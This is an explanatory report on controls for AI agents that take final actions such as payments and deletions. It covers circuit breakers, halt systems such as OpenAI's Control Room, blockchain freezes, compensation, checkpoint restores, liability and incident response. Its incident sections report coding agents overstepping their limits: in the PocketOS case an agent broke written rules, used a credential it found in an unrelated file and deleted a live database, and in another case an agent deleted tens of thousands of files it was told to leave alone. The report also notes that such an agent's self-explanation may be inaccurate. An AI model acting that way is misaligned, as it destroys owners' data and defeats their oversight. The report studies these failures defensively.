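Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Even a short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices steadied and then began to recover.

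A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to interrupt, because traders who expect the market to close try to sell before it does. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close together that traders could see the first halt as a warning of the second. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule, saying that it had produced a magnet effect. In March 2020 the American rule stopped trading on four days, and a working group of exchanges and market participants later found no significant sign of the effect. The wider gap between the American thresholds may explain the difference, but so may many other differences between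 the two markets.

The magnet effect requires people who can see the threshold coming and gain by acting first. Depositors on a public lending platform can do both, so a visible limit on total withdrawals may start a run. A company's own payments agent isn't competing with anyone to move money first, but its owner should still make sure that it doesn't rush its remaining payments as it nears a limit.

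A stock-market halt stops everyone, but a trading firm also needs a way to stop its own trading. Knight Capital, an American firm that executed share orders for other brokers, couldn't do so in time on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server did not detect that customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders into the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

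Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While trading continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

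An agent's owner could easily repeat each of these failures. A warning has to reach a person or program that will act on it. A limit that appears only on a dashboard doesn't stop anything. Whoever is on call should stop the agent before investigating what is wrong with it.

### False alarms

Making a breaker easier to trigger stops more harm but also interrupts more ordinary work. Since harmful actions are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Cai and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless transactions in their main test, compared with 16% for an existing tool. But their detector's overall accuracy fell from 98% in that test to 76% on a separate set of attacks, so a buyer shouldn't expect the published rate in a new setting. Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks*, report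 a much lower false-positive rate of 0.074% for one narrow class of attack, with an average detection time of 150 milliseconds.

The agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 payments a year, one of them a harmful mistake. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms a year and at most one real one. With a 0.074% rate, it would raise fewer than one false alarm a year. But at that rate, a detector that watches a million harmless blockchain transactions would still raise about 740 false alarms.

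Whether this is tolerable depends on how much each stop costs. In the table of expected costs, the breaker costs less than a keyholder in the slow theft only if it has no more than about one false alarm a year. If it stopped only payments to new recipients, each stop would cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, and the breaker could have about twelve false alarms a year and still cost less than a keyholder. A designer can therefore make the breaker more sensitive if each stop blocks fewer payments. A system can also respond in steps, sending payments to a reviewer at a low threshold and stopping them altogether at a higher one.

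Thresholds work best on quantities that the agent can't misreport. The wallet's own records give the total paid, the number of new recipients and the number of refused requests. A mismatch between the balance the agent is working from and the actual balance is another good trigger.

An attacker may learn the threshold and stay below it, but the breaker still limits *r*, which gives people time to find the slow losses it doesn't stop. If it trips at $1,200 an hour, a thief who avoids tripping it needs at least ten hours to take $12,000, and someone will probably be at work by then.

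### Abuse of the pause

Anyone who can stop a system can also stop it for bad reasons. A competitor could trigger an automatic stop just before a payment deadline by planting text that makes an agent behave suspiciously. A thief with the pause key to a lending platform could block repayments while prices fall, and borrowers would lose their collateral. The owner could also pause the system to trap users' money, or lose the only key while it is paused.

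*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (Ivanov, Guo and Yan, 2021) proposes a "safe pause" for token contracts. Any one of several trustees can freeze all transactions, but the freeze ends automatically at a deadline, and nobody can impose another for some time afterwards. A thief who steals one trustee's key can therefore interrupt transactions but can't keep them frozen indefinitely.

The forced restart is dangerous because it happens whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Compound needed more than a week to repair its 2021 bug, so a 48-hour pause would have ended with the bug still there. Attackers could also wait for the period when nobody may pause the service again. If a service holds other people's money, one trustee might be allowed to pause it for a day, with several needed to extend the pause. Users should be able to withdraw their money during a pause if that is safe.

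A company's own agent shouldn't restart by itself. Nobody outside the company has money locked in it, and its owner's failure to respond is a reason for more caution. When the deadline passes, the system should alert a second person and keep the agent off. People can make urgent payments by hand while it is off. To limit abuse, the system should record who stopped the agent and why, and a key that has been used to stop it several times without good reason should lose that power until somebody investigates.

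### Stopping an agent midway

OpenAI has published the fastest figure for halting an AI model on command. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that its central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Control Room*, also from OpenAI, describes that system, which tracks the models running across the company's research computers, including those that act as agents. If Control Room itself fails, it is built to stop the models' output, like the missed check-in in the table of triggers. The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research systems, not to agents that its customers run.

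The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene, so they cover only the last part of the response time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff use the full 30 minutes, the halt takes up only about 2% of the time between the alert and the stop. An agent that makes a payment every ten seconds would make about 180 during the half hour and three or four more during the 35 seconds. The rule is still a good one, because the process stops unless staff clear the alert. But final actions, such as these payments, should be blocked while staff investigate.

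Stopping a model's output doesn't cancel what the model has already sent. A payment may be on its way to the bank, a signed authorisation may remain valid for another minute, and a scheduled transfer may be waiting in a timelock. Helper agents that the first agent started may still be running. The stop procedure should cover each of these.

The halt may also leave a task half done. If an agent moving a company's payroll to a new provider is stopped after cancelling the old payments but before scheduling the new ones, nobody gets paid. Because the agent may be faulty, letting it finish is risky. It is safer to block new final actions at once and have ordinary software complete or reverse the current step by a rule that a person approved beforehand. The designer can also order the steps so that a halt does little damage, for example by scheduling the new payments for a later date before cancelling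 the old ones.

Restarting an agent can cause a double payment, just as a retry can, if the agent was stopped before it recorded a result. To prevent this, the software should record each final action before submitting it and add the outcome afterwards. If an entry has no outcome, the agent should stay off until somebody has confirmed with the bank or on the blockchain what happened. The agent should restart from current balances and the list of unfinished actions, not from old conversations as Lobstar Wilde did. Its exposure cap should be set low until its first payments have proved correct.

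## Recovering after a final action has gone wrong

Once an agent has sent money that its owner can't recall, the company that issued the token, the validators who run the network or the recipient can sometimes still block the money or send it back.

### Who else can intervene

| Who acted | Case | Amount frozen or recovered | Time after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Tether, January 2026 | $182 million | Not a theft |
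| Validators, then a vote | Cetus on Sui, May 2025 | $162 million | About a week to the vote |
| Community, by changing the ledger | The DAO on Ethereum, 2016 | $50–60 million | About five weeks |
| Community, by changing the ledger | Balancer on Gnosis Chain, December 2025 | $9.4 million | 49 days |
| Friendly parties who got there first | Ronin bridge, August 2024 | About $14 million | Within minutes |
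| The thief, after negotiation | Euler, 2023 | About $200 million | About three weeks |

The issuer of a token often controls the contract that records everyone's balance and can use it to stop an address from sending the token. Elem and Talmon report that Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze at the time. Circle reserves a similar right over USDC. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them, so a thief has a reason to swap stolen tokens for them quickly.

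After thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, the validators froze most of the stolen money by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' addresses. Returning it was harder because only the thieves held the keys. The validators voted on a software upgrade that would move the money without the thieves' signatures, and the crypto news site The Defiant reports that the vote closed after two of its seven days. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*, validators holding 90.9% of the stake voted yes, not counting the foundation's own stake.

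The upgrade let one address act as the thieves for only two transactions, one for each of their accounts. The money was to go to a wallet that needed four of six keys to make a payment, with two keys each for Cetus, the foundation and an auditor. The foundation planned to sign only if another signer couldn't, so Cetus normally needed the auditor's agreement to pay anyone.

The best-known change to a ledger followed the theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's capital (Travers Smith, *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, 2026). The fund's rules kept the ether locked for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a change that moved it to a contract from which investors could withdraw. The change took effect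 on July 20. People who rejected it kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. A split like this, in which old and new software no longer agree, is called a hard fork.

Gnosis Chain used a hard fork to recover a much smaller sum. HODLFM reports that Gnosis validators blocked the attacker's address immediately after the Balancer theft of November 3, 2025, trapping about $9.4 million. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* gives December 22 as the planned date of the fork, and crypto.news confirms that it went ahead. The fork therefore came 49 days after the theft, not the roughly 30 that Elem and Talmon give.

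Both communities could take weeks only because the money was already stuck. A rescue by friendly parties has to happen during the attack. Some traders run bots that watch for profitable transactions and submit their own copies first. In August 2024 such bots copied an attack on the Ronin bridge and recovered about $14 million, according to OpenZeppelin. In July 2023 another trader got ahead of a thief at the exchange Curve, took $5.4 million and returned it the same day. This works when anyone can exploit the flaw, but it can't recover a mistaken payment, because only the recipient can move the tokens.

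The remaining option is to persuade whoever has the money to return it. Euler, a lending platform, lost $197 million in March 2023 and had no administrator who could intervene quickly. Fortune (2023) reports that lawyers and law enforcement officials pressured the thief into returning $200 million, which took about three weeks. The same article describes a deal in which a hacker returned more than $1 million to Tender.fi and kept $97,000 as a reward.

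Courts can force some of these parties to act. After thieves took $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022, some of the money went into accounts at Oasis, a crypto application. The English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known weakness in its own contracts to take the money back. Travers Smith understands that the application was not designed to allow this. But court orders come late. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reported one on November 23, 2026, 25 days after the theft. By then, the list of addresses linked to the stolen money had reached 26,000.

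### What came back from Drift and KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. On April 18, 2026, attackers got its bridge to accept a false message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, nominally worth about $292 million. They used these as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from lending platforms, and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

Arbitrum has a Security Council that can change its core contracts immediately if nine of twelve members sign. Two or three days after the theft (accounts differ on the date), the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it did this in a single Ethereum transaction. The council added a function to the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. It moved the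 ether to an address that only a later governance decision can unlock, then restored the original contract.

The council therefore froze about 24% of the nominal loss, or 30% of what the attackers had borrowed. ForkLog (2026) reports that nine of the twelve members backed the measure, the minimum required. The freeze couldn't affect funds on other chains. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the attackers moved another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin afterwards.

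Freezing the ether didn't return it to anyone. Arbitrum's token holders approved its release, but Unlock Blockchain reports that a May 1 court order temporarily barred them from moving it. An owner who hears that an exchange or network has "secured" a mistaken payment may similarly wait months to get it back.

Travers Smith's review, which runs to April 30, lists no frozen funds for Drift, whose attackers quickly moved the money to Ethereum and laundered it. The review describes compensation instead. Tether committed $127.5 million to a recovery pool linked to revenue, and users were to receive tradable tokens representing a claim on the pool. Tether's commitment is 43% of the $295.7 million that Drift later counted as lost, and users get it only as the pool pays out. KelpDAO's relief fund had more than $300 million by April 30, partly as loans. Other companies chose to contribute because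 the failure threatened them too. They are unlikely to do the same for a company whose agent paid the wrong person.

### Whether anyone should have such powers

Supporters of the Gnosis fork argued that doing nothing is also a decision. Lefteris Karapetsas, the founder of a portfolio-tracking company, wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". On Arbitrum's forum, several people pointed out that the thieves would have moved the ether before a full vote could finish.

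The objection is that the same power can be used against anyone. Robby Greenfield, who supported the Arbitrum freeze, pointed out on the forum that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that the mechanism doesn't restrict this to thieves. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to. Travers Smith adds that if investigators trace stolen money to the wrong address, the council takes an innocent person's property, and that person may then have a claim against the council or whoever received it.

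Elem and Talmon compare these powers with states of emergency, which governments tend to renew, as Israel has done since 1948. Arbitrum shows signs of the same habit. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by December 2026 token holders were voting on whether to give Binance ether and Arbitrum tokens frozen after the Binance theft. A second freeze isn't necessarily an abuse, but the first makes it easier to justify. Philippe Schommers, the head of infrastructure at Gnosis, who proposed the fork there, also said that validators should eventually lose the ability to censor transactions.

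Public opinion doesn't clearly favor or oppose such interventions. Elem and Talmon used software to score the tone of 271 posts about them, and the average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is practically neutral. They also cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 with a working freeze function and 19 more that could add one with minor changes. Since some networks already have this power, it seems better to declare and limit it, as Sui did with its two named transactions, than to let users discover it during a theft.

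The dispute matters less to an agent's owner than it seems, because these powers are for recovering stolen money, and a mistaken transfer usually isn't stolen. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, had asked for a gift. A community is also unlikely to change its ledger over $250,000. The owner's one practical choice is the form of payment. If the agent pays with a token that has an issuer, the owner can ask the issuer for help after a mistake, but the issuer can also freeze the owner's money.

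### Compensating steps in ordinary software

Companies have long had to undo work that several separate systems did together. The standard method, the saga, comes from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A long job consists of steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. For every step except the last, the designer writes a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If step *j* + 1 fails, the system runs

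*C*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁,

so the job ends either complete or compensated.

Suppose an agent reserves stock, books a courier and pays the supplier. If the payment fails, the software cancels the courier and then releases the stock. But other people may have seen the intermediate state. Releasing the stock doesn't bring back a customer whom the shop turned away while it was reserved. The compensating steps can also fail, so they must be safe to repeat.

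A final action has no *C*, so it should come last, after every step that might fail. If the agent paid the supplier first and then found no courier, the saga could not undo the payment. If a job has two final actions, no order is completely safe. The software must make the second almost certain to succeed before it starts the first, for example by setting the money aside and checking both recipients.

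Kang and colleagues describe two systems that adapt the idea for AI agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions while it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order if something fails. This saves programmers from writing them all, but a model that gets a tool's effects wrong may also generate the wrong action to undo them. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, divides a repair into short transactions and records its actions on a stack. It keeps or rejects each transaction based on a measure of severity, and a separate agent undoes the rejected ones. This suits configuration changes, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

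There is little evidence on how well compensation works for agents. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach on their customer-service tasks. It raised the average score in only seven of 18 combinations of model and company, and in the worst case the score fell from 0.455 to 0.211. As with their own gate, the scores don't show whether the compensating steps repaired anything.

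### Restoring the agent does not undo its actions

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state. If the agent goes wrong, an operator can restore an earlier checkpoint. This resets the agent's memory but does not undo its external actions.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make it repeat a final action. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays an invoice at 10:05, and an operator restores the checkpoint at 10:10. The restored agent sees the invoice as unpaid and pays it again. A payment service that detects repeated requests may not prevent this, because it typically relies on a reference number that stays the same. Ordinary software resends the same request after a crash, but a language model writes a new one, perhaps with a new reference or a slightly different description, and the service processes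 it as a second payment.

Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict retries after an agent is restored from a checkpoint. The record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or restoring the agent would erase it. When the restored agent proposes a payment, the software can look for an earlier one to the same recipient for the same invoice. If it finds one, it should return the earlier result without paying again. It should refer any difference in the amount or account to a person. A used approval may also reappear in the agent's restored memory, so the approval gate has to keep its own list of used approvals.

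Restoring an agent to a checkpoint works better when its environment can be restored too. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, restored the agent and its test environment together and let the agent keep only the lessons from the failed attempt. Average success across three benchmarks rose by up to 6.57 percentage points. Their method discards the agent's beliefs about its current position because the restore makes them false. A real payment, however, still stands after the agent is restored, so the agent must remember making it.

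### Undo commands that destroy later work

Even when an action can be undone, someone may have used the same file or record in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with small files, Git (the usual system for tracking changes to code) and the SQLite database.

| Agent's action | Method of undoing it | Nothing changed afterwards | Somebody made a later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Restore the whole saved copy | Worked, 4 of 4 | Erased the later work, 8 of 8 |
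| Edited a file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Worked, 4 of 4 | Declined and kept the later work, 8 of 8 |
| Edited a file | Three-way merge | Worked, 4 of 4 | Kept later edits to another paragraph, 4 of 4; declined on the same line, 4 of 4 |
| Saved a commit in Git | Step back one commit | Worked, 2 of 2 | Removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's, 2 of 2 |
| Created a database table | Delete the table | Worked, 2 of 2 | Deleted the colleague's new row too, 2 of 2 |

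A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. When the agent and a colleague have edited the same line, no rule can determine which words should stay, so a person has to decide.

After the deletion, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have shown a perfect recovery and missed the damage. A proper test has to confirm both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

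Git's documented undo also failed, even with no later changes, if the agent had committed while a merge of two branches was pending. The undo restored the files and the branch but lost Git's records of the merge in progress, so the next commit would look like an ordinary edit, with no link to the second branch. The undo is safe only if the software first checks that no merge is pending.

An undo can also come too late. SQLite's ordinary rollback command did nothing after the agent's update, because the tool had committed the change before it returned. Waghmare and Sufi could still reverse the update by writing back the old value if the row hadn't changed since. If it had, the reversal left the newer value in place.

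These were small tests on one computer, and the later changes came one at a time, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice or what happens when two people make changes at once. They do show that recovery can fail even in a simple setup. An agent's owner should allow an undo only if nobody has changed the same item since, and should treat a refused undo as a normal outcome that a person handles.

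### Who bears the loss

AI has no legal personhood in the United States, so responsibility for an agent's mistakes must fall on a user, developer, platform operator or other recognised party, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). For a payment, it usually falls on the account holder, because payment law assigns responsibility according to who authorised the transfer, not whether it was wise.

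In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. It doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to the account, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The rule refers to people, and an agent is software the consumer chose to run, so a bank will probably treat its payments as the consumer's own. The consumer has a better case if planted instructions made the agent pay a thief, but the bank can still argue that the agent had permission to pay.

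Companies have less protection. Their transfers mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Once the bank has accepted a payment order, the sender generally needs the bank's agreement to cancel it, even if the payment was a duplicate, too large or meant for somebody else.

Refunds also depend on consent under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017. If the payer didn't consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. If the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, they generally can't revoke the order once the bank has received it. An owner who connects an agent to an account and lets it confirm payments has probably consented to them in advance. If the payer supplies the wrong account number, the bank isn't liable, but it must make reasonable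 efforts to recover the money. Britain's reimbursement rule for scams doesn't cover an agent's accidental overpayment, and it is unclear whether it covers fraud that deceived only the agent.

The owner may still have a claim against the recipient, since the law generally requires people to return money they received by mistake, but enforcing that claim can be slow. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and sent them nearly $900 million. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it, and an appeals court did not rule in the bank's favour until September 2022. Those lenders were known financial firms with money, whereas the owner may be unable to identify who holds a blockchain address.

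### Insurance and reserves

Insurance may not cover these losses either. Deposit insurance pays when a bank fails, not when a customer pays the wrong person. A crime policy typically covers theft, but an insurer may argue that a payment by the company's own agent was a mistake, not theft. Liability insurance covers claims by other people, such as customers whose data the agent emailed to a stranger, but not the company's own losses. The company should ask its insurer to state in writing whether it covers three cases: an agent that makes a mistake on its own, one that follows planted instructions, and one whose keys a thief has stolen.

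A reserve is simpler, and the exposure cap determines its size. The agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 payments a year, and on average one is a harmful mistake. Its reviewer misses 11% of these mistakes, and the cap limits each loss to $5,000. The expected loss is $550 a year, but a $550 reserve would be far too little in a year when a mistake gets through. A reserve of $5,000 covers one such loss, which is enough in all but about one year in 180. An insurance policy with a $5,000 deductible would pay nothing for these mistakes, but it would help with losses the cap doesn't limit, such as an error in a large one-time payment or a failure of the cap itself.

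### The first hour

OpenZeppelin advises deciding before an incident who may pause the system, who will inform the public and how to preserve the evidence. With those decisions made, one person can stop the agent while another works on recovering the money. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's transfer sold everything in about 15 minutes, so whoever is trying to recover the money has to start making calls without waiting to learn what went wrong.

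1. *Minutes 0 to 5.* Block new payments at the wallet or bank, cancel those still waiting, and revoke the agent's keys. Note the amount, recipient and transaction number of the bad payment.
2. *Minutes 5 to 15.* Contact whoever can still hold the money: the receiving bank or exchange, the token's issuer, and the recipient, with a plain request to return it. Tell the company's own bank in writing that the agent no longer has access.
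3. *Minutes 15 to 30.* Copy the agent's logs, its conversation and the records of the approval gate. Do not restore a checkpoint or restart the agent, since either could repeat the payment or overwrite the evidence.
4. *Minutes 30 to 45.* List everything else the agent did in the same session, including permissions it granted and messages it sent. Suspend other agents that use the same tool or have read the same documents.
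5. *Minutes 45 to 60.* Report a suspected theft to the police, because an exchange or issuer may want an official request before it freezes anything. Notify the insurer and anyone whose data or money the agent has exposed.

Repairs to files and databases can wait until the hour is over, because they are the part of the recovery most likely to destroy somebody else's work if people rush them.

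## Which blockchain controls carry over to other agent deployments

Most agents work outside blockchains. They pay suppliers through a bank, edit databases, send email or change files on a laptop, and a few operate machines. Many of these actions are also final, but the controls that protect a blockchain wallet rely on features that these settings often lack.

### What the controls rely on

Five conditions matter most.

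1. *Every action passes one enforced point.* A token can't move unless its contract allows the transfer, whichever program sends the request. Caps, approvals and pauses all need such a point, because an agent that can go around a control isn't bound by it.
2. *Software can compute the effect beforehand.* A simulation shows which balances a transaction would change.
3. *Value is a number.* A cap can add up payments, and a circuit breaker can measure how fast money is leaving.
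4. *The state is public.* Outsiders can watch balances and scheduled changes and raise the alarm.
5. *Designers can program a delay.* A contract can hold an approved action for two days without anyone's cooperation.

Blockchains meet these conditions much better than most other settings do, but not perfectly. The attackers at Bybit and Drift changed the rules at the point where they were enforced, and a thinly traded token has no reliable price.

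### Five other settings

Bank payments come closest to blockchain transactions. The amount is a number, and a bank can refuse a payment above a limit or require a second person's approval. But a company with accounts at three banks and several cards has to set limits at each place that enforces them. Outsiders can't see pending payments, so the company has to watch them itself.

With databases and cloud services, an administrator can often delete the same data through a website, through an API (an interface through which programs send commands) or from inside the database. The effect of a deletion is easier to predict than that of a blockchain transaction, because many databases can run the deletion as a trial, count the affected rows and then cancel it, although the rows have no price by which to measure the loss.

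An email draft shows the recipients and attachments, but no software can compute what a recipient will do with the email. A delay works well, but only until the email is sent.

On a developer's own computer, the agent usually runs with the developer's permissions, so there is no single point where every action can be observed unless somebody builds one. However, files are easy to copy, so trial runs and restoration take little effort.

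Physical equipment has obvious quantities to limit, such as speed, dose and temperature, and a separate controller can enforce the limits. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why that controller should be separate. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, after its designers had replaced hardware safety locks with software checks. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, the older Therac-20 had a similar software error, but its hardware locks prevented overdoses. Prediction is harder to provide because sensors can be wrong, and so is delay, because a chemical reaction doesn't stop while a command waits for approval.

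| Control | Bank payments | Databases and cloud | Email and publication | Developer's own computer | Physical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | Yes: the bank can add up amounts and refuse | Partly: it can count rows or disks, but not their value | Partly: it can count recipients, but one may be too many | Partly: it can count files, if something outside the agent does the counting | Yes: a separate controller can limit speed or dose |
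| Check of the effect beforehand | Partly: amount and account are known, but a trial payment is rarely possible | Yes: a trial run shows what would change | Partly: the draft shows the content, but not the consequences | Yes: the command can run on a copy first | Partly: the model of the machine may be wrong |
| Several approvers | Yes: banks can require two people | Partly: every route to the deletion has to require them | Partly: suits a press release, too slow for daily mail | No: the developer is usually the only person there | Partly: suits a planned restart, too slow for steering |
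| Delay | Yes: most invoices can wait | Yes: the host can keep deleted data for a while | Yes, but only before sending | Yes: changes can wait until the developer accepts them | Partly: the process goes on in the meantime |
| Automatic stop | Partly: catches a run of payments, but not a single large one | Partly: one command can delete everything | Partly: stops a mailing midway, but can't recall what has gone | Partly: has to act within seconds | Yes, if there is a safe state to stop in |
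| Recovery | Rarely: needs the receiving bank or the recipient | Yes: from backups the agent can't reach | No: nobody can make a reader forget | Yes: from copies on another machine | Rarely: a repair takes time, and an injury may be permanent |

Approvals carry over less well than a blockchain designer might expect. A multisig works because the money can't move without the signatures, but most companies enforce a second approval in one program and leave other ways to reach the same system without requiring that approval. Delays carry over best because they only need someone willing to keep the old state for a while.

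### PocketOS: a live database deleted by one request

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder and Railway, the company that hosted the database, have published accounts that agree on the main events.

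The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it found a login that didn't match. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It looked for a token (a string that programs use as a password), found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account, and it also erased the volume's backups because Railway kept them in the same volume.

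Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent did find the token on the user's machine, and the API deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps at another site. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days after the deletion. Crane wrote before the recovery, so the post's statement that three months of reservations were gone is out of date.

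The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what happened.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower access, down to a single project, but concedes that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped. The web addresses belonged to the live service, so a token for changing them would probably have needed access to the live project, and Abdelwahab describes no token that permits address changes but not deletions.

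Several controls would have failed or come too late. Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings, and the agent broke them. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. A circuit breaker that measures the rate of deletions would have had only one request to measure. Requiring the volume's name to be typed would stop a careless person, but an agent can type the name, so Crane proposes confirmation through a channel the agent can't use by itself.

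The 48-hour delay would have worked, because Crane noticed the loss quickly enough to alert Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and undoing a scheduled deletion would have taken moments. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the backups, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway had an earlier warning in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, where a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

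### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The evidence for the second case is weaker. It comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files.

The fullest retelling is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The developer was repairing software that analyses stock options, and told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 Windows folder links to the working files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement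 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

The developer used Git, but the script also deleted Git's stored versions of the files, which were on the same computer. This left a list of thousands of file names without their contents.

If the account is accurate, a reviewer would probably have approved the script, because it appeared to clear a test folder and the pointers were easy to overlook. Once it started, a person had less than two minutes to notice and stop it. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a limit of 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the job needed, would have stopped it after about 15 seconds and saved at least 40,000 working files.

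Better still, the developer could have run the agent under a separate Windows account that could read the originals but not change them. The developer had given the right instruction, but only as text. Under that account, Windows would have blocked the deletions whatever the script did.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar case, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Such tests should run on a machine that holds no important data.

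### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing anonymous sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to the server where it was stored. Örn (2026) notes in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about AI being involved.

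TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved. TV4 is not a neutral party, but a named executive and an investigation are stronger evidence than unnamed sources, so this case should not be counted as an agent failure.

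Nobody disputes that the edited season was gone and that Mastiff's backup had failed. Editors have to re-edit the season from the raw footage, which survived, and the launch has moved from November to 2027.

An approval gate for agents would not have helped if a person deleted the files. A tested backup, or a server that kept deleted files for a month, would have saved the season's files whether a person or an agent deleted them.

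### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a broader view than the unusual cases that reach the news. It covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them someone was harmed, in 49 someone demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 described a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

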